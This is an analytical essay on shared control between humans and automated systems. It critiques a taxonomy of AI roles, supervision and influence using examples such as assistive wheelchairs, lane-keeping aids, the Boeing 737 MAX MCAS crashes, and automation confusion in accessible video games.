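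Cimolino and Graham write that a Complementary design gives parts of the human's task to the AI "in their entirety", and that in such games the human and the AI perform different tasks at the same time. In *Automation Confusion*, Cimolino, Chen and colleagues (2023) similarly define partial automation, the games version of shared control, as dividing control of a game between the player and an automated system.

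So Mascetti and colleagues have found a faulty definition rather than a missing category. The simplest repair would be to drop the requirement that a Complementary system also be Supportive, though some Complementary systems would still be both. Shilkrot and colleagues' digital airbrush, which Cimolino and Graham also class as Complementary, chooses the color itself but shares control of the trigger with the painter, pushing back when the painter is about to cover an area twice. The airbrush combines a separate task with help on a shared one, whereas *Alienated* has only separate tasks. The scheme's AI role dimension does not distinguish these two arrangements, though a designer choosing between them would need it to.

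Cimolino and Graham define the Reciprocal role by the human's ability to hand tasks over and take them over. Mascetti and colleagues equate this role with an arrangement in which both players can perform every action at any time, but two people whose controllers both steer the same car may never hand over or take over a task.

The everyday sense of "delegate" adds to the confusion. *Improving Accessibility through Partial Automation*, a summary from Cimolino and Graham's own EQUIS Lab, describes the technique in the exercise games as one that "delegates control of inaccessible game inputs to an AI partner". In the scheme, however, Delegated refers to tasks the human could perform, and the player can't perform these. A player who could pedal but preferred not to might get exactly the same help from the software, and the role would then arguably be Delegated. AI role therefore still depends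 partly on who is using the system, as "extend" and "relieve" did.

### Who hands out the tasks

In all 55 systems, according to Cimolino and Graham, only the human allocates the tasks. Their search could have found systems in which the AI does this, because the search terms included "adaptive automation", a name for systems that shift work between people and machines as conditions change.

The drone's automatic return is the hardest case for this claim, because the software takes over from the pilot a few seconds after the signal drops, without anyone asking it to. The claim still holds if flying home was always the software's task and was simply inactive until the signal failed. That reading is consistent with classifying the drone as Reciprocal, but it means "allocates" somewhat overstates what the pilot did.

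One of the rescue robots in the survey takes over when its operator performs poorly. Cimolino and Graham classify the software's role as Supportive, presumably because driving is still the operator's task, and they record the takeover under Supervision and Mediation. Many people would instead say that the software had reassigned the driving to itself, so Cimolino and Graham's finding depends partly on how they separate the dimensions. In many of these systems, software can overrule a person's commands without being classified as allocating tasks.

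They based the five roles on this finding, and none of the roles describes software that decides which jobs the human should do. A warehouse system that assigned some items to a robot arm and the rest to the person operating it remotely would have no obvious place on the AI role dimension.

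## Supervision: who monitors and corrects whom

Dividing up the tasks doesn't settle what happens when one actor does its task badly. Cimolino and Graham cover this with the Supervision dimension, which has four categories:

- **Unsupervised:** neither actor corrects the other.
- **By AI:** the software monitors the human and acts when the human makes a mistake.
- **By Human:** the human monitors the software and acts when the software makes a mistake.
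- **Mutual:** each monitors and corrects the other.

EMS Air Guitar is an Unsupervised system that helps people strum an imaginary guitar along with music. It uses electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) to make the person's arm strum. It has no sensors, so it can't detect whether the arm moved at the right moment. The person may well notice a mistimed strum, but the design doesn't depend on them to correct it.

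A wheelchair that steers its user away from obstacles belongs to the By AI category. So does Craniostar, a tool for cutting into the skull that steers the drill back when it strays from a reference path. Cimolino and Graham think this category suits tasks in which the software can detect the human's mistakes. The supervision is therefore limited to mistakes the software can detect. For example, a wheelchair's sensors can show that the user is about to hit a wall, but not that the user is heading to the wrong building.

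The human is the supervisor in Supervisory Steady-Hand. The surgical robot injects tiny amounts of fluid (microinjection) on its own, while a surgeon watches and verifies that the injection succeeded. Verifying an injection afterwards is different from stopping one that is going wrong, but the By Human category covers both.

Volvo's Lane Keeping Aid is classified as Mutual because the software corrects a drifting driver and the driver can overpower a mistaken correction. The Mavic Air 2 drone has the same label, even though its two checks operate at different times. The software helps prevent collisions while the pilot flies by hand, and the pilot watches the drone while it flies itself.

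The survey's five lane-keeping assistants do much the same job, but together they cover all four categories. SAE levels would not show this difference.

### Pulling in opposite directions

Two actors can work against each other without either supervising the other. In Cimolino and Graham's example, a wheelchair steers right to avoid an obstacle while its user steers left. If both routes are safe, neither actor has made a mistake.

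The example is awkward, because Cimolino and Graham classify every wheelchair in their survey as By AI. They distinguish conflict from supervision by whether one actor believes the other to be in error, and a wheelchair's software may contain nothing that corresponds to such a belief. In the blended wheelchair that Ezeh and colleagues tested, the planner's weight α depends only on the distance to the nearest obstacle. Rearranging their formula gives the change that the software makes to the user's command:

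change = α × (planner's velocity − user's velocity)

The change is zero when the two commands agree. For a given α, it grows with the difference between them, whatever the reason. The software alters the user's command both when the user is heading straight for a pillar and when the user is passing it safely on the side the software did not choose. Cimolino and Graham nevertheless describe a wheelchair of this kind as supervising its user.

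Other software does judge the human's command, as Sentouh and colleagues' lane-keeping assistant does before it ignores the driver's steering.

The labels make most sense as descriptions of what the designers intend. Designers blend the commands to prevent collisions, so the blending counts as supervision even though the formula treats a collision course and a detour the same way. The distinction still matters to the user, because a chair that has detected a mistake should enforce its correction, whereas one that has only picked another route should probably let the user override it.

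### What a supervisor has to do

If Supervisory Steady-Hand starts an injection in the wrong place, the surgeon has to see where the needle is, recognize that the position is wrong, decide to step in, and do so before the needle causes harm. The surgeon also needs a control that stops the robot.

| Step | What the supervisor needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Information about what the other actor is doing | A person looks away, or a sensor gives a false reading |
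| Recognize an error | The competence to tell a mistake from a sensible action | Software treats a swerve around a ladder as a mistake |
| Decide to intervene | An understanding that correcting the mistake is the supervisor's job | A person waits for the software to deal with it |
| Intervene in time | Enough time to understand the situation and act | The car hits the obstacle before the driver brakes |
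| Have an effect | Authority over the system | The other actor ignores or undoes the correction |

Supervision fails if any one step fails. If a supervisor completed each of the five steps 95 percent of the time, and the steps failed independently, the supervisor would correct only about 77 percent of errors.

People and software tend to fail at different steps of supervision. Software doesn't get bored and can react in milliseconds, but it may not know that a car is swerving to avoid a ladder. A driver would understand why but is more likely to be looking elsewhere.

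Making one step easier can make another harder. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) discusses this trade-off for warning systems. A system that reacts to slight signs of trouble gives people time to respond but produces more false alarms, which lead some people to stop trusting it. A stricter threshold produces fewer false alarms but may leave too little time to respond.

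Whether the human or the automation has control can depend on a single threshold. *Can Shared Control Improve Overtaking Performance?* describes an experiment in which one of the two test systems switched off its automation when the driver applied more than 3 newton-meters of torque to the wheel. A driver who recognized a hazard and reacted at once, but applied only 2.5 newton-meters, would not have switched it off.

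### A supervisor with little to do

The main limitation of the four labels is that they indicate who is meant to correct whom, but not whether that actor can. For example, the label By Human applies both to a surgeon watching every movement of a needle and to a bored driver on an empty highway.

The cognitive psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) why human supervisors are often poorly placed to monitor and correct automation. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator then spends most of the time monitoring and gets little practice at the skills an emergency requires, and so needs more training than before. If a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, the operator also has to judge the work of a more capable controller. The same difficulty arises when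 a person asks an AI agent for work they couldn't do themselves.

De Winter and colleagues list three pitfalls of automation beyond the fading skills, overreliance and poor awareness already familiar from aviation. People's workload swings between too little and too much, they may take more risks because the machine seems to protect them, and they may refuse to use it when it would help.

The evidence for these pitfalls varies in strength. On lost skills, de Winter and colleagues reproduce results from a 1958 experiment by Ammons and colleagues, in which people practiced keeping a model plane level and pointed straight ahead. Those who came back after one or two years performed worse than at the end of their practice but recovered within about 15 minutes. A short refresher session might therefore be enough for a pilot, but a supervisor in an emergency doesn't have time for one.

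There is little experimental evidence that automation itself erodes skills, because a proper test would require one group to give up the automation for a long time while another kept using it. One study found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who land less often. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from practice.

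*Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness* provides more direct evidence on attention. Participants took a five-minute reaction test after supervising a self-driving car and after driving manually. When no music played during the drives, 72 percent reacted more slowly after supervising. In one study, the average reaction time was 318 milliseconds after supervising and 302 after manual driving. In another, it was 294 after supervising and 273 after manual driving. Only the second difference was statistically significant, and the first study had just nine people in this analysis.

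A delay of 22 milliseconds is small: a car traveling at 100 kilometers per hour covers about 60 centimeters in that time. The participants' increased lapses of attention after supervising are more worrying, because a driver who misses a hazard altogether loses much more than 22 milliseconds. The researchers took these measurements after the drives, so the results describe the participants' state after supervising and don't show how they would have handled a failure on the road.

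Researchers have studied the handover in detail. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 129 experiments on how quickly drivers take over from Level 3 automation, which lets them stop watching the road until the car signals. Engineers typically discuss giving these drivers 10 to 30 seconds to get ready. At 100 kilometers per hour, the car covers 280 to 830 meters in that time, so it would have to detect a problem from at least that far away. Supervising Level 2 automation is harder because the driver may have to notice the problem without a signal.

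Reliable automation can make people slower to step in. In a 2018 experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, also described by de Winter and colleagues, drivers braked closer to a collision when the automation had been 100 percent reliable than when it had been 50 percent reliable or when they drove manually. They may have assumed the car would deal with the problem. So improving the software can weaken the human check on it, although total accidents may still fall if failures become rare enough.

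In several experiments, however, drivers with a reason to stay attentive were more aware of their surroundings with automation than without it, probably because they didn't have to steer or control the speed.

Drivers can react more slowly and still be safer. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy* (2021) used a driving simulator to compare a manual takeover, in which the driver got full control, with a shared one, in which the automation kept helping. Drivers braked later in the shared takeover, but most kept a larger safety margin. Their minimum time to collision, which is how long two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed course or speed, increased by more than 0.2 seconds. In urgent situations, however, the shared takeover made some drivers less safe. Reaction times alone would not have shown the benefit, and the harm to some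 drivers would have been hidden in an average.

### When the machine usually stops

David Abbink, one of de Winter's coauthors, thinks the pitfalls come from traded control, not from automation itself. He favors haptic shared control, in which the driver keeps steering and feels the automation's forces through the wheel. A person who keeps acting should catch the machine's mistakes more easily. A coauthor argues in the same article that traded control is the better way to make roads safer.

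In *Shared control impairs cognitive control*, Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) tested whether staying active is enough. They adapted the stop-signal task, a standard laboratory test in which a person must abandon an action when a signal appears. People pressed a force-sensitive space bar to track something on a screen, much as a driver uses a pedal to hold a speed, and had to stop when the screen turned red. In some parts of the experiment, the researchers told them that an AI would usually, but not always, stop for them.

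People were significantly slower to stop when they were sharing control with the AI, even when it did not intervene. *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*, another account of the experiment, reports 40 participants. Bissett told the podcast Remaining Human that the effect appeared in nearly every individual. The usual explanations for a driver's slow reactions don't apply, because the participants had no phones to distract them, were looking at the screen, and were still pressing the bar.

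The result is less surprising if people were deliberately leaving the stopping to the AI, since someone who expects a machine to stop for them most of the time has a reason to wait and see whether it does. Bissett accepted in the interview that neglect might be part of the explanation. But knowing that the AI was fallible didn't protect participants, and drivers of partly automated cars get much the same warning from the owner's manual.

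The effect may not be specific to machines. *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control* (Siri, Abubshait and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier experiments found people worse at stopping when they acted jointly with another human. Pressing a space bar is also far simpler than driving, and a driver who fails to stop has much more to lose than a participant in an experiment.

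Even so, the experiment is evidence against treating hands on the controls as proof that a person is ready to intervene. It also bears on Abbink's argument that emergency braking largely avoids the pitfalls. He reasons that it acts only at the last moment, for example 0.8 seconds before a collision, and that no driver keeps a foot on the accelerator trusting it to stop the car. That is plausible for a system that a driver rarely experiences, but in the experiment the AI stopped for people often enough that they could come to expect it. The more routinely software corrects someone, the less safe it is to assume that the person will act when the software doesn't.

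### The Boeing 737 MAX

In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, software repeatedly corrected the pilots for a mistake they had not made. Boeing had given the aircraft larger engines, which tended to push the nose up in some conditions. It therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how MCAS worked. When the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted, MCAS moved the stabilizer if a sensor showed too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabilizer again five seconds later.

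On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the flight. The pilots used their switches to bring the nose back up each time, but they only partly countered the last few movements. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Neither the pilots' manuals nor their training covered MCAS. The Indonesian investigators listed this omission among nine contributing factors, which the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, a US congressional investigation also found that Boeing had failed to tell pilots that the system existed.

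Another crew had encountered the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely. They noticed that the plane was trimming itself nose-down, and the captain used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* adds that a third pilot, riding in the cockpit's spare seat, recognized what was happening. The fault was therefore survivable, but having an observer who wasn't busy flying the plane may have helped.

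After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual with a description of the symptoms and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On March 10, 2019, the pilots of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used them. But the plane was still trimmed nose-down, and they had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. About half a minute before the crash, the flight data suggest that the electric motor was on again. MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and all 157 people on board died. According to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, the investigation concluded that the crew could not have recovered without an applicable procedure or appropriate training.

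De Winter and colleagues would not call MCAS shared control, because they exclude systems that stabilize an aircraft. It fits Cimolino and Graham's broader definition, since MCAS and the pilots were both moving the stabilizer in real time. The Supervision label would be Mutual, because MCAS was meant to correct the pilots if the nose rose too far, and Boeing counted on the pilots to correct MCAS if it acted wrongly.

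Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement, act immediately and follow memorized procedures, all without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing tested pilots in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the false sensor reading that caused the movement in both accidents. That reading also triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and it set off a stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to lose lift. The pilots in the accidents therefore faced several problems at once, with no explanation that connected them, rather than the single problem tested in the simulator.

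Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement as "major", two categories below "catastrophic". But Fortune (2020) reports that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an erroneous activation and concluded that the condition could be catastrophic.

The supervision failed in both directions. MCAS lacked accurate information because it relied on one sensor at a time, so it corrected a pilot error that hadn't occurred. The Lion Air pilots could see and feel the nose going down and responded, but they didn't know the cause. Their switches gave them authority for only a few seconds before MCAS acted again. The cutout switches would have given them lasting authority, but the pilots first had to recognize which of several emergency procedures applied.

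Boeing's redesign addressed several of these weaknesses. According to Boeing, MCAS now acts only if both sensors agree and only once in response to a false reading, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The company also said it was updating its manuals and pilot training. The revised system would still be labeled Mutual.

### Responsibility and effectiveness

A defender of the scheme could reply that a classification of designs need only state who is responsible for correcting whom. Cimolino and Graham describe the dimension roughly this way, writing that a design "embeds assumptions about the supervisory relationships among actors". If the label depended on how well the supervision worked, the same car would change category whenever its driver got tired.

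The reply is right about what the label should mean. A designer has to assign responsibility before anyone can test whether the arrangement works, and two designs that work equally well can assign it differently. But it is dangerous to treat the assignment as evidence of safety. US certification guidance allowed Boeing to assume that pilots would respond correctly, and Boeing used that assumption to decide how serious a failure would be.

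Assigning responsibility also affects who is blamed. De Winter and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Beckers and colleagues, who asked people about a crash that followed a sudden failure of a car's automation. The driver could in principle have prevented the crash by paying attention. Respondents blamed the driver rather than the manufacturer or lawmakers, even though inattention is a predictable result of asking someone to watch a machine that rarely fails.

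The best solution is to keep the four labels and add a separate measure of effectiveness, which would apply to a particular design, a particular group of users and a particular kind of error. For each direction of supervision, it would record:

- the share of errors that the supervisor corrects before they cause harm
- how long the correction takes compared with the time available, including for the slowest people
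- how often the supervisor "corrects" an action that was right
- whether the correction lasts or the other actor can undo it

The test conditions would matter as much as the numbers. Participants should know only what ordinary users know, and they should face the failure after a long uneventful period, with all the alarms that would accompany a real one. Testing drivers who have just been told that the automation is about to fail would not fairly show how drivers respond after an hour on the highway.

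The measure has to count wrong corrections because they can do more harm than the right ones prevent. Suppose a driver makes four dangerous steering errors a year. An assistant that the driver can't override corrects three of them but also blocks five sensible maneuvers. If each uncorrected error and each blocked maneuver is equally dangerous, the total rises from four to six. Now suppose the driver can overpower the assistant, and does so in four of the five cases where it is wrong but also in one of the three where it is right. The total falls to three. In this example, By AI supervision makes the driver less safe and Mutual supervision makes them safer, but the order could be reversed with a worse driver or a better assistant.

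This is difficult to measure, particularly for rare failures. The NTSB noted that a 2002 study by the FAA and industry had found no method for estimating how likely people were to make errors when operating a particular design. By 2019 the NTSB thought better methods probably existed, but regulators didn't require manufacturers to use them. It recommended that the FAA develop tools for checking assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures, and then make those tools part of certification.

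## Influence: how each actor's actions depend on the other's

Cimolino and Graham's Influence dimension describes how each actor interprets and responds to the other's control signal. A supervisor watches for mistakes, but actors can influence each other without looking for any. For example, two people carrying a table adjust to each other's pace without thinking that the other's is wrong.

The four categories are defined in words, but their differences are easier to see as functions. Let h be the human's command, a the AI's command, and s the state of the system and its surroundings, such as a car's position and the bend ahead of it. Either actor's command can depend on s. The categories differ in whether each actor's command also depends on the command the other gave a moment earlier.

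| Category | Human's command | AI's command | What depends on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | h = f(s) | a = g(s) | Neither command depends on the other |
| Interpreted | h = f(s) | a = g(s, h) | The AI's command depends on the human's |
| Guided | h = f(s, a) | a = g(s) | The human's command depends on the AI's |
| Codependent | h = f(s, a) | a = g(s, h) | Each command depends on the other |

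### One example of each

In *Alienated*, the Influence is Independent. The software decides when to fire based on the state of the game, not on the button presses the player uses to reverse the character's direction. The player can decide when to change direction without knowing when the next shot is coming.

*Gekku Aim*, the game that corrects a player's aim, is Interpreted. The software aims at the opponent closest to where the player was pointing. If opponents are at 30 and 60 degrees, a shot aimed at 38 degrees leaves at 30, and one aimed at 52 degrees leaves at 60. The opponents haven't moved, so the difference must come from the player's command.

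A sketching assistant by Kianzad and colleagues is Guided. A person draws boundary lines on paper, and the device then pushes the pen away from them. The person feels the push and adjusts the next stroke. Guidance can also be purely informational. A surgical instrument by Payne and colleagues amplifies the forces at its tip so that the surgeon can feel how hard it is pressing and decide how to respond.

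Shilkrot and colleagues' digital airbrush is Codependent. Its trigger pushes back when the painter is about to cover an area twice. The painter can then ease off or press harder, and the device responds in turn. Because the painter and the device influence each other through physical force, this is an example of haptic shared control.

Codependent actors form a feedback loop that may or may not settle. Suppose the painter starts by pressing with 2 newtons and adds half a newton for every newton of resistance. The trigger starts by resisting with 1 newton and adds half a newton for every newton of pressure. The forces settle at about 3.3 newtons from the painter and 2.7 from the trigger, and the airbrush is pleasant to use. If each side instead added 1.2 newtons for every newton from the other, the airbrush would still be Codependent, but it would be unpleasant to use because the forces would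 keep rising until the painter gave up or the motor reached its limit.

### Influence through the system

The state s complicates these definitions because it depends on what both actors have already done. In *Alienated*, the software shoots from wherever the player has moved the character, so the player's earlier commands affect what the software does. If this counted as influence, hardly any shared control system could be Independent, since the two actors by definition control the same thing.

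The label makes sense only if it refers to direct dependence. The test is to hold the state fixed, change one actor's command and see whether the other's changes. It does in *Gekku Aim* but not in *Alienated*.

Some published labels are hard to reconcile with this test. Ezeh and colleagues compared their blended wheelchair with another design, in which the planner models the user's intentions and picks a command that the user should find agreeable. Cimolino and Graham list the blended chair as Interpreted and the other as Independent, but their own descriptions suggest that these labels are reversed. The user of the blended chair does affect where it goes, but this happens when the system merges the two commands, which is a matter of Mediation.

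Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) is another awkward case. Cimolino and Graham classify EMS Air Guitar and the koto-playing system as Guided but Muscle-Plotter, which draws graphs, as Independent, perhaps because Muscle-Plotter's user has nothing to respond to while the software draws. But the electrodes in EMS Air Guitar can also make the user strum without deciding to, so "Guided" covers both a person who responds to a hint and a person whose arm the machine moves.

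### Responding, correcting and guessing

Influence and Supervision are easy to confuse because a supervisor usually has to respond to the other actor. Some systems in the survey have Influence without Supervision, and others have Supervision without Influence.

Engel and colleagues' drone software counteracts the unstable flight that short delays can cause. Cimolino and Graham class its Influence as Interpreted, because it uses the pilot's commands, and the software as Unsupervised, because it doesn't monitor for pilot errors. Steering assistance in *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe* turns the kart when the player is about to drive off the course, so they class it as supervision by the AI. But they class its Influence as Independent, because the software can do this by monitoring the kart and the track, without using the player's steering input.

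Software can also examine a person's command and overrule it without guessing what the person wants. In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe a copilot that intervenes only when its own action has a higher expected value than the human's across all possible goals. They tested it on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player must land a spacecraft gently. Tipping the craft over is bad wherever the player wants to land, so the copilot can prevent it without knowing the intended landing spot.

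The participants reported more autonomy with this copilot than with a conventional one, and preferred it both to the conventional copilot and to flying alone. The drawback of its restraint is that it does not correct a pilot who drifts from the intended landing place toward another suitable one, because the drift would be right for somebody with a different goal.

This copilot would count as Interpreted, since whether it acts depends on what the human does. The name is a little misleading because it suggests that the software infers an intention, as *Gekku Aim* does when it picks a target. The definition requires only that the AI's actions depend on the human's. A designer needs to know whether a system infers intentions, because one that does can infer the wrong intention and help the user do something they didn't want to do.

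### Automation confusion

A person can respond sensibly to automation only if they can tell its actions from their own. Designers sometimes blur the difference on purpose. Kasahara and colleagues modified Wired Muscle, a device that stimulates a person's forearm so that their hand closes in time to catch a falling ruler. If the hand closes before the person has noticed the ruler falling, the catch may not feel like theirs. The modified device therefore delays the stimulation slightly, which slows the reaction but lets the person still feel in control.

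The blurring is usually accidental. Cimolino and colleagues call players' confusion about what they control and what the automation controls "automation confusion". In an earlier study, the EQUIS Lab found it in some of the six people with spinal cord injuries who tried the lab's exercise games. In the 2023 experiment, researchers looked for it in ten adults who had each played less than 100 hours of video games in their lives. These adults wanted to play with their children, siblings or friends but found it difficult to keep up.

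They played two games for about 15 minutes each, using only the space bar. *Ninja Showdown* is a fighting game based on rock, paper, scissors. A sword beats a bomb, a bomb beats a dart and a dart beats a sword. Pressing the space bar makes the player's character, Emi, use her sword. If the player doesn't press it, the software chooses the bomb or the dart. The opponent reveals his weapon before the player has to decide, and a thought bubble beside Emi shows what she will use if the player does nothing.

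The rules make it possible to work out when the player needs to take account of the software's choice:

| Opponent's weapon | If the player presses | If the player doesn't press | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb | Win | Tie with the bomb, lose with the dart | Press |
| Dart | Lose | Win with the bomb, tie with the dart | Don't press |
| Sword | Tie | Win with the dart, lose with the bomb | Depends on the thought bubble |

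Emi's thought bubble matters only when the opponent has a sword. The player should then leave her alone if she is thinking of a dart, and press for a tie if she is thinking of a bomb. In this case the human's best command depends on the AI's, as in a Guided system.

In the other game, a version of *Spelunky*, the software makes an explorer run, jump and climb through caves. The player presses the space bar to make the explorer use a whip, a rope or a bomb. The software selects which one, and a thought bubble shows the selection. If the software has selected nothing, the player hears "Nah" or "Huh".

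A researcher explained the controls before each game, and both games began with a tutorial. Even so, nine of the ten players became confused about the controls at least once. Eight of them believed at some point that the space bar made the explorer jump or pick things up, which only the software could do. Some pressed it in time with the jumps, which the researchers call "shadowing". One of these players said it felt like her own instinct was making the explorer jump, although she noticed that he sometimes jumped when she hadn't pressed anything.

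One woman made the opposite error. She expected the space bar to produce a bomb, saw a sword instead, and concluded that she probably couldn't control either fighter.

Five players misread Emi's thought bubble as a prediction of the opponent's weapon, which did more harm than ignoring it would have. If the bubble showed a bomb, they pressed for the sword, because a sword beats a bomb. One player did this while the opponent was already holding a dart, and lost. The bubble still influenced these players, as its designers intended. Calling such a game Guided means only that information passes from the software to the player, not that the player understands it.

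False beliefs lasted because the players' tests seemed to confirm them. One woman guessed that the "b" key controlled the bomb, pressed it, and saw Emi produce a bomb by coincidence. If the software had picked between the bomb and the dart at random, this test would have succeeded half the time, and one player in eight would have seen it succeed three times in a row. Another player pressed the left or right side of the space bar to steer the explorer, which sometimes seemed to work even though she knew it shouldn't.

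Seven players pressed keys to confirm theories of this kind. A better test is to not press the key and see whether the action happens anyway. The players who did both developed the most accurate understanding of the games. Others stopped trying to understand them. One concluded that she could win every round by pressing the space bar constantly, and often didn't notice when she lost.

Nine of the ten said they would rather have played without the automation. When the researchers let one of them try *Spelunky* with full manual controls, she couldn't get across the first set of platforms.

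Cimolino and colleagues recommend giving players as much control as possible, training them before they play, and telling them what to do when they dislike the automation's actions. They also suggest reinforcing the icons with speech, so that Emi would say she was thinking of using a dart. Players would then have been less likely to mistake her plan for the opponent's.

Only ten people took part, and apart from that one brief attempt, nobody played a manual version for comparison. Some of the confusion may therefore have come from the games rather than the automation, since people who rarely play games would find a new one confusing anyway. But without automation, players could not have believed that they controlled a jump that the software performed. The experiment is good evidence that showing people what software is about to do doesn't ensure that they understand it.

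### A human copilot and a software one

Mascetti and colleagues compared automation with the help that many disabled players already get from another person. Their 13 participants had upper-limb impairments, and seven had muscular dystrophy. They played *Rocket League*, a game of soccer played with cars, in which the player has to steer, accelerate, brake, jump and use short bursts of speed called boosts. Each person played one match of about five minutes with a human copilot and another with a software copilot, and the researchers varied which came first.

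GamePals let participants choose which actions to control themselves, and these choices stayed the same in both matches. The software copilot was an adapted version of Nexto, a bot that plays *Rocket League* at a superhuman level. Several times a second, Nexto read the game state and worked out all the commands it would need to drive the car alone. GamePals then discarded its commands for the actions the participant controlled. Mascetti and colleagues class this as Independent and Unsupervised because the bot received no information about the participant's commands and was not asked to correct them.

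This design helps explain much of what went wrong. The bot's commands made sense as a set, but the car received only some of them. One participant, P10, was reversing toward the ball when the bot jumped to turn the car around, which is easier in the air. P10 was steering, didn't know that the jump was the start of a turn, and landed facing the wrong way. The bot also had the position of everything on the field, so it would jump for a ball that the participant couldn't see.

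All 13 people finished both matches, and seven said they couldn't have played without a copilot. Seven preferred the human copilot, five preferred the software, and the paper doesn't report the other participant's preference. Those who preferred the human mostly found the cooperation more natural, partly because they could talk. Those who preferred the software liked not having to depend on anyone, and two of them thought it played better and was easier to predict. Ten participants said they would keep using the software at home, including five who had preferred the human. The software can be useful even to someone who prefers a human copilot, because the human may be at work or asleep.

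With the human copilot, participants conceded an average of 0.38 more goals than they scored, while with the software copilot they scored 0.08 more than they conceded. Neither this difference nor any difference in workload or enjoyment was statistically significant. The researchers had calculated that they needed at least 17 people to detect even a large effect reliably, so these results can't establish that the copilots were equally good.

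Experience may have affected which partner people preferred. Three of the five people who had played *Rocket League* before preferred the software, compared with two of the eight who hadn't. An experienced player is more likely to recognize that an odd jump is a clever one. All three participants who already shared controls with other people, in a weekly gaming group, preferred the human. These groups are far too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that people may prefer partners whose actions they have learned to understand.

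### Independent in name

The participants and the software did affect each other. P12 had given the steering to the copilot but kept the boost. In one episode, the copilot was heading for the ball and P12 boosted to get there sooner. This used up fuel, so the copilot turned away from the ball toward a place where the car could refuel. P12 couldn't understand why. The copilot received no information about which buttons P12 was pressing, but it responded to the fuel level, which P12's boosting had lowered.

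Either P1 or the copilot could make the car jump. With the human copilot, P1 made 22 of the 35 jumps (63 percent). With the software copilot, P1 made only 4 of 76 (5 percent). Mascetti and colleagues interpret this as P1 relying more on the copilot. If they are right, P1's commands depended on the software's, which is what Guided means. However, a car that is already in the air also offers fewer chances to jump, and the figures cover only one person in two matches.

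"Independent" therefore describes how the designers built the software. They can withhold the human's commands from the program, but they can't easily stop a person from noticing what the program does and changing their own behavior.

Mascetti and colleagues also saw similar confusion in the 2023 experiment. Four participants forgot which actions were theirs, and one of them, P9, couldn't understand why the car kept jumping. P5 took credit for a good jump that the software had made. P12 boosted correctly toward the ball, then accepted the blame when the copilot failed to hit it.

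Another kind of confusion arose when participants knew that the copilot had acted but not why. P3 sometimes stopped playing for a while as a result. This confusion was particularly common with the software copilot, but misunderstandings also occurred with the human one. The researchers therefore propose the broader term "collaboration confusion", which covers any partner. The term is useful because it separates forgetting who controls the jump, which calls for a reminder whoever the copilot is, from not understanding the reason for a jump, which calls for an explanation.

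### Corrections that nobody designed

Mascetti and colleagues found that copilots helped both by working toward the same result as the participant and by correcting the participant's actions. The human copilot countersteered when P3 turned too far. The software boosted when participants failed to accelerate, and it braked when P4 was going too fast. P4 appreciated this and said the copilot kept the car's speed under control even while P4 was accelerating.

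P4 was describing a supervisor, but the software was Unsupervised. The bot could not detect that P4 was pressing the accelerator. It braked because the car was moving faster than the bot would have driven it, and it would have done the same if the car had been rolling down a slope.

Steering assistance in *Mario Kart 8 Deluxe* can work in much the same way, by reacting to the vehicle's position rather than the player's actions. Cimolino and Graham classify it as supervision, presumably because Nintendo built it to keep players on the track. Nexto was not built to manage another driver's speed. Two programs can therefore have nearly the same effect on a player but receive different Supervision labels.

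This matters if users form expectations from what they experience. A player who thinks the copilot is looking after the speed may reasonably stop looking after it themselves. In *Rocket League* the worst result is a missed ball, but the driver of a real car who mistook a coincidence for a safety feature would be relying on protection that didn't exist.

The evidence for this is thin. The paper quotes only one participant, P4, describing the software's actions as a correction. The researchers identified the other cases by watching recordings, where they could see that a boost had got a stationary car moving, but not whether the participant thought of it as help, interference or neither.

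### Coordinating by talking

The human copilot and the participants talked throughout their matches, and Mascetti and colleagues sorted the talk into six kinds. The software couldn't speak or listen, so when playing with it the participants often turned to the researcher supervising the session, or said afterwards what they had wanted from the software.

| Kind of talk | With the human copilot | With the software copilot |
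|---|---|---|
| Instructing | The copilot explained overtime as a tied match was about to end | Three participants needed to ask which goal to aim for |
| Signaling | The copilot explained that the handbrake had made the car turn faster | One participant suggested on-screen arrows to announce the copilot's moves |
| Planning | P5 arranged for the copilot to boost at the kickoff | P10 asked the supervisor to explain the copilot's strategy |
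| Commanding | P7 told the copilot to jump | Three participants proposed voice commands |
| Motivating | The copilot praised a save | Nobody asked for this |
| Small talk | P6 said the game was like wheelchair soccer | Nobody asked for this |

Small talk distracted some participants and made some of their play less precise, but several also said that it improved the collaboration.

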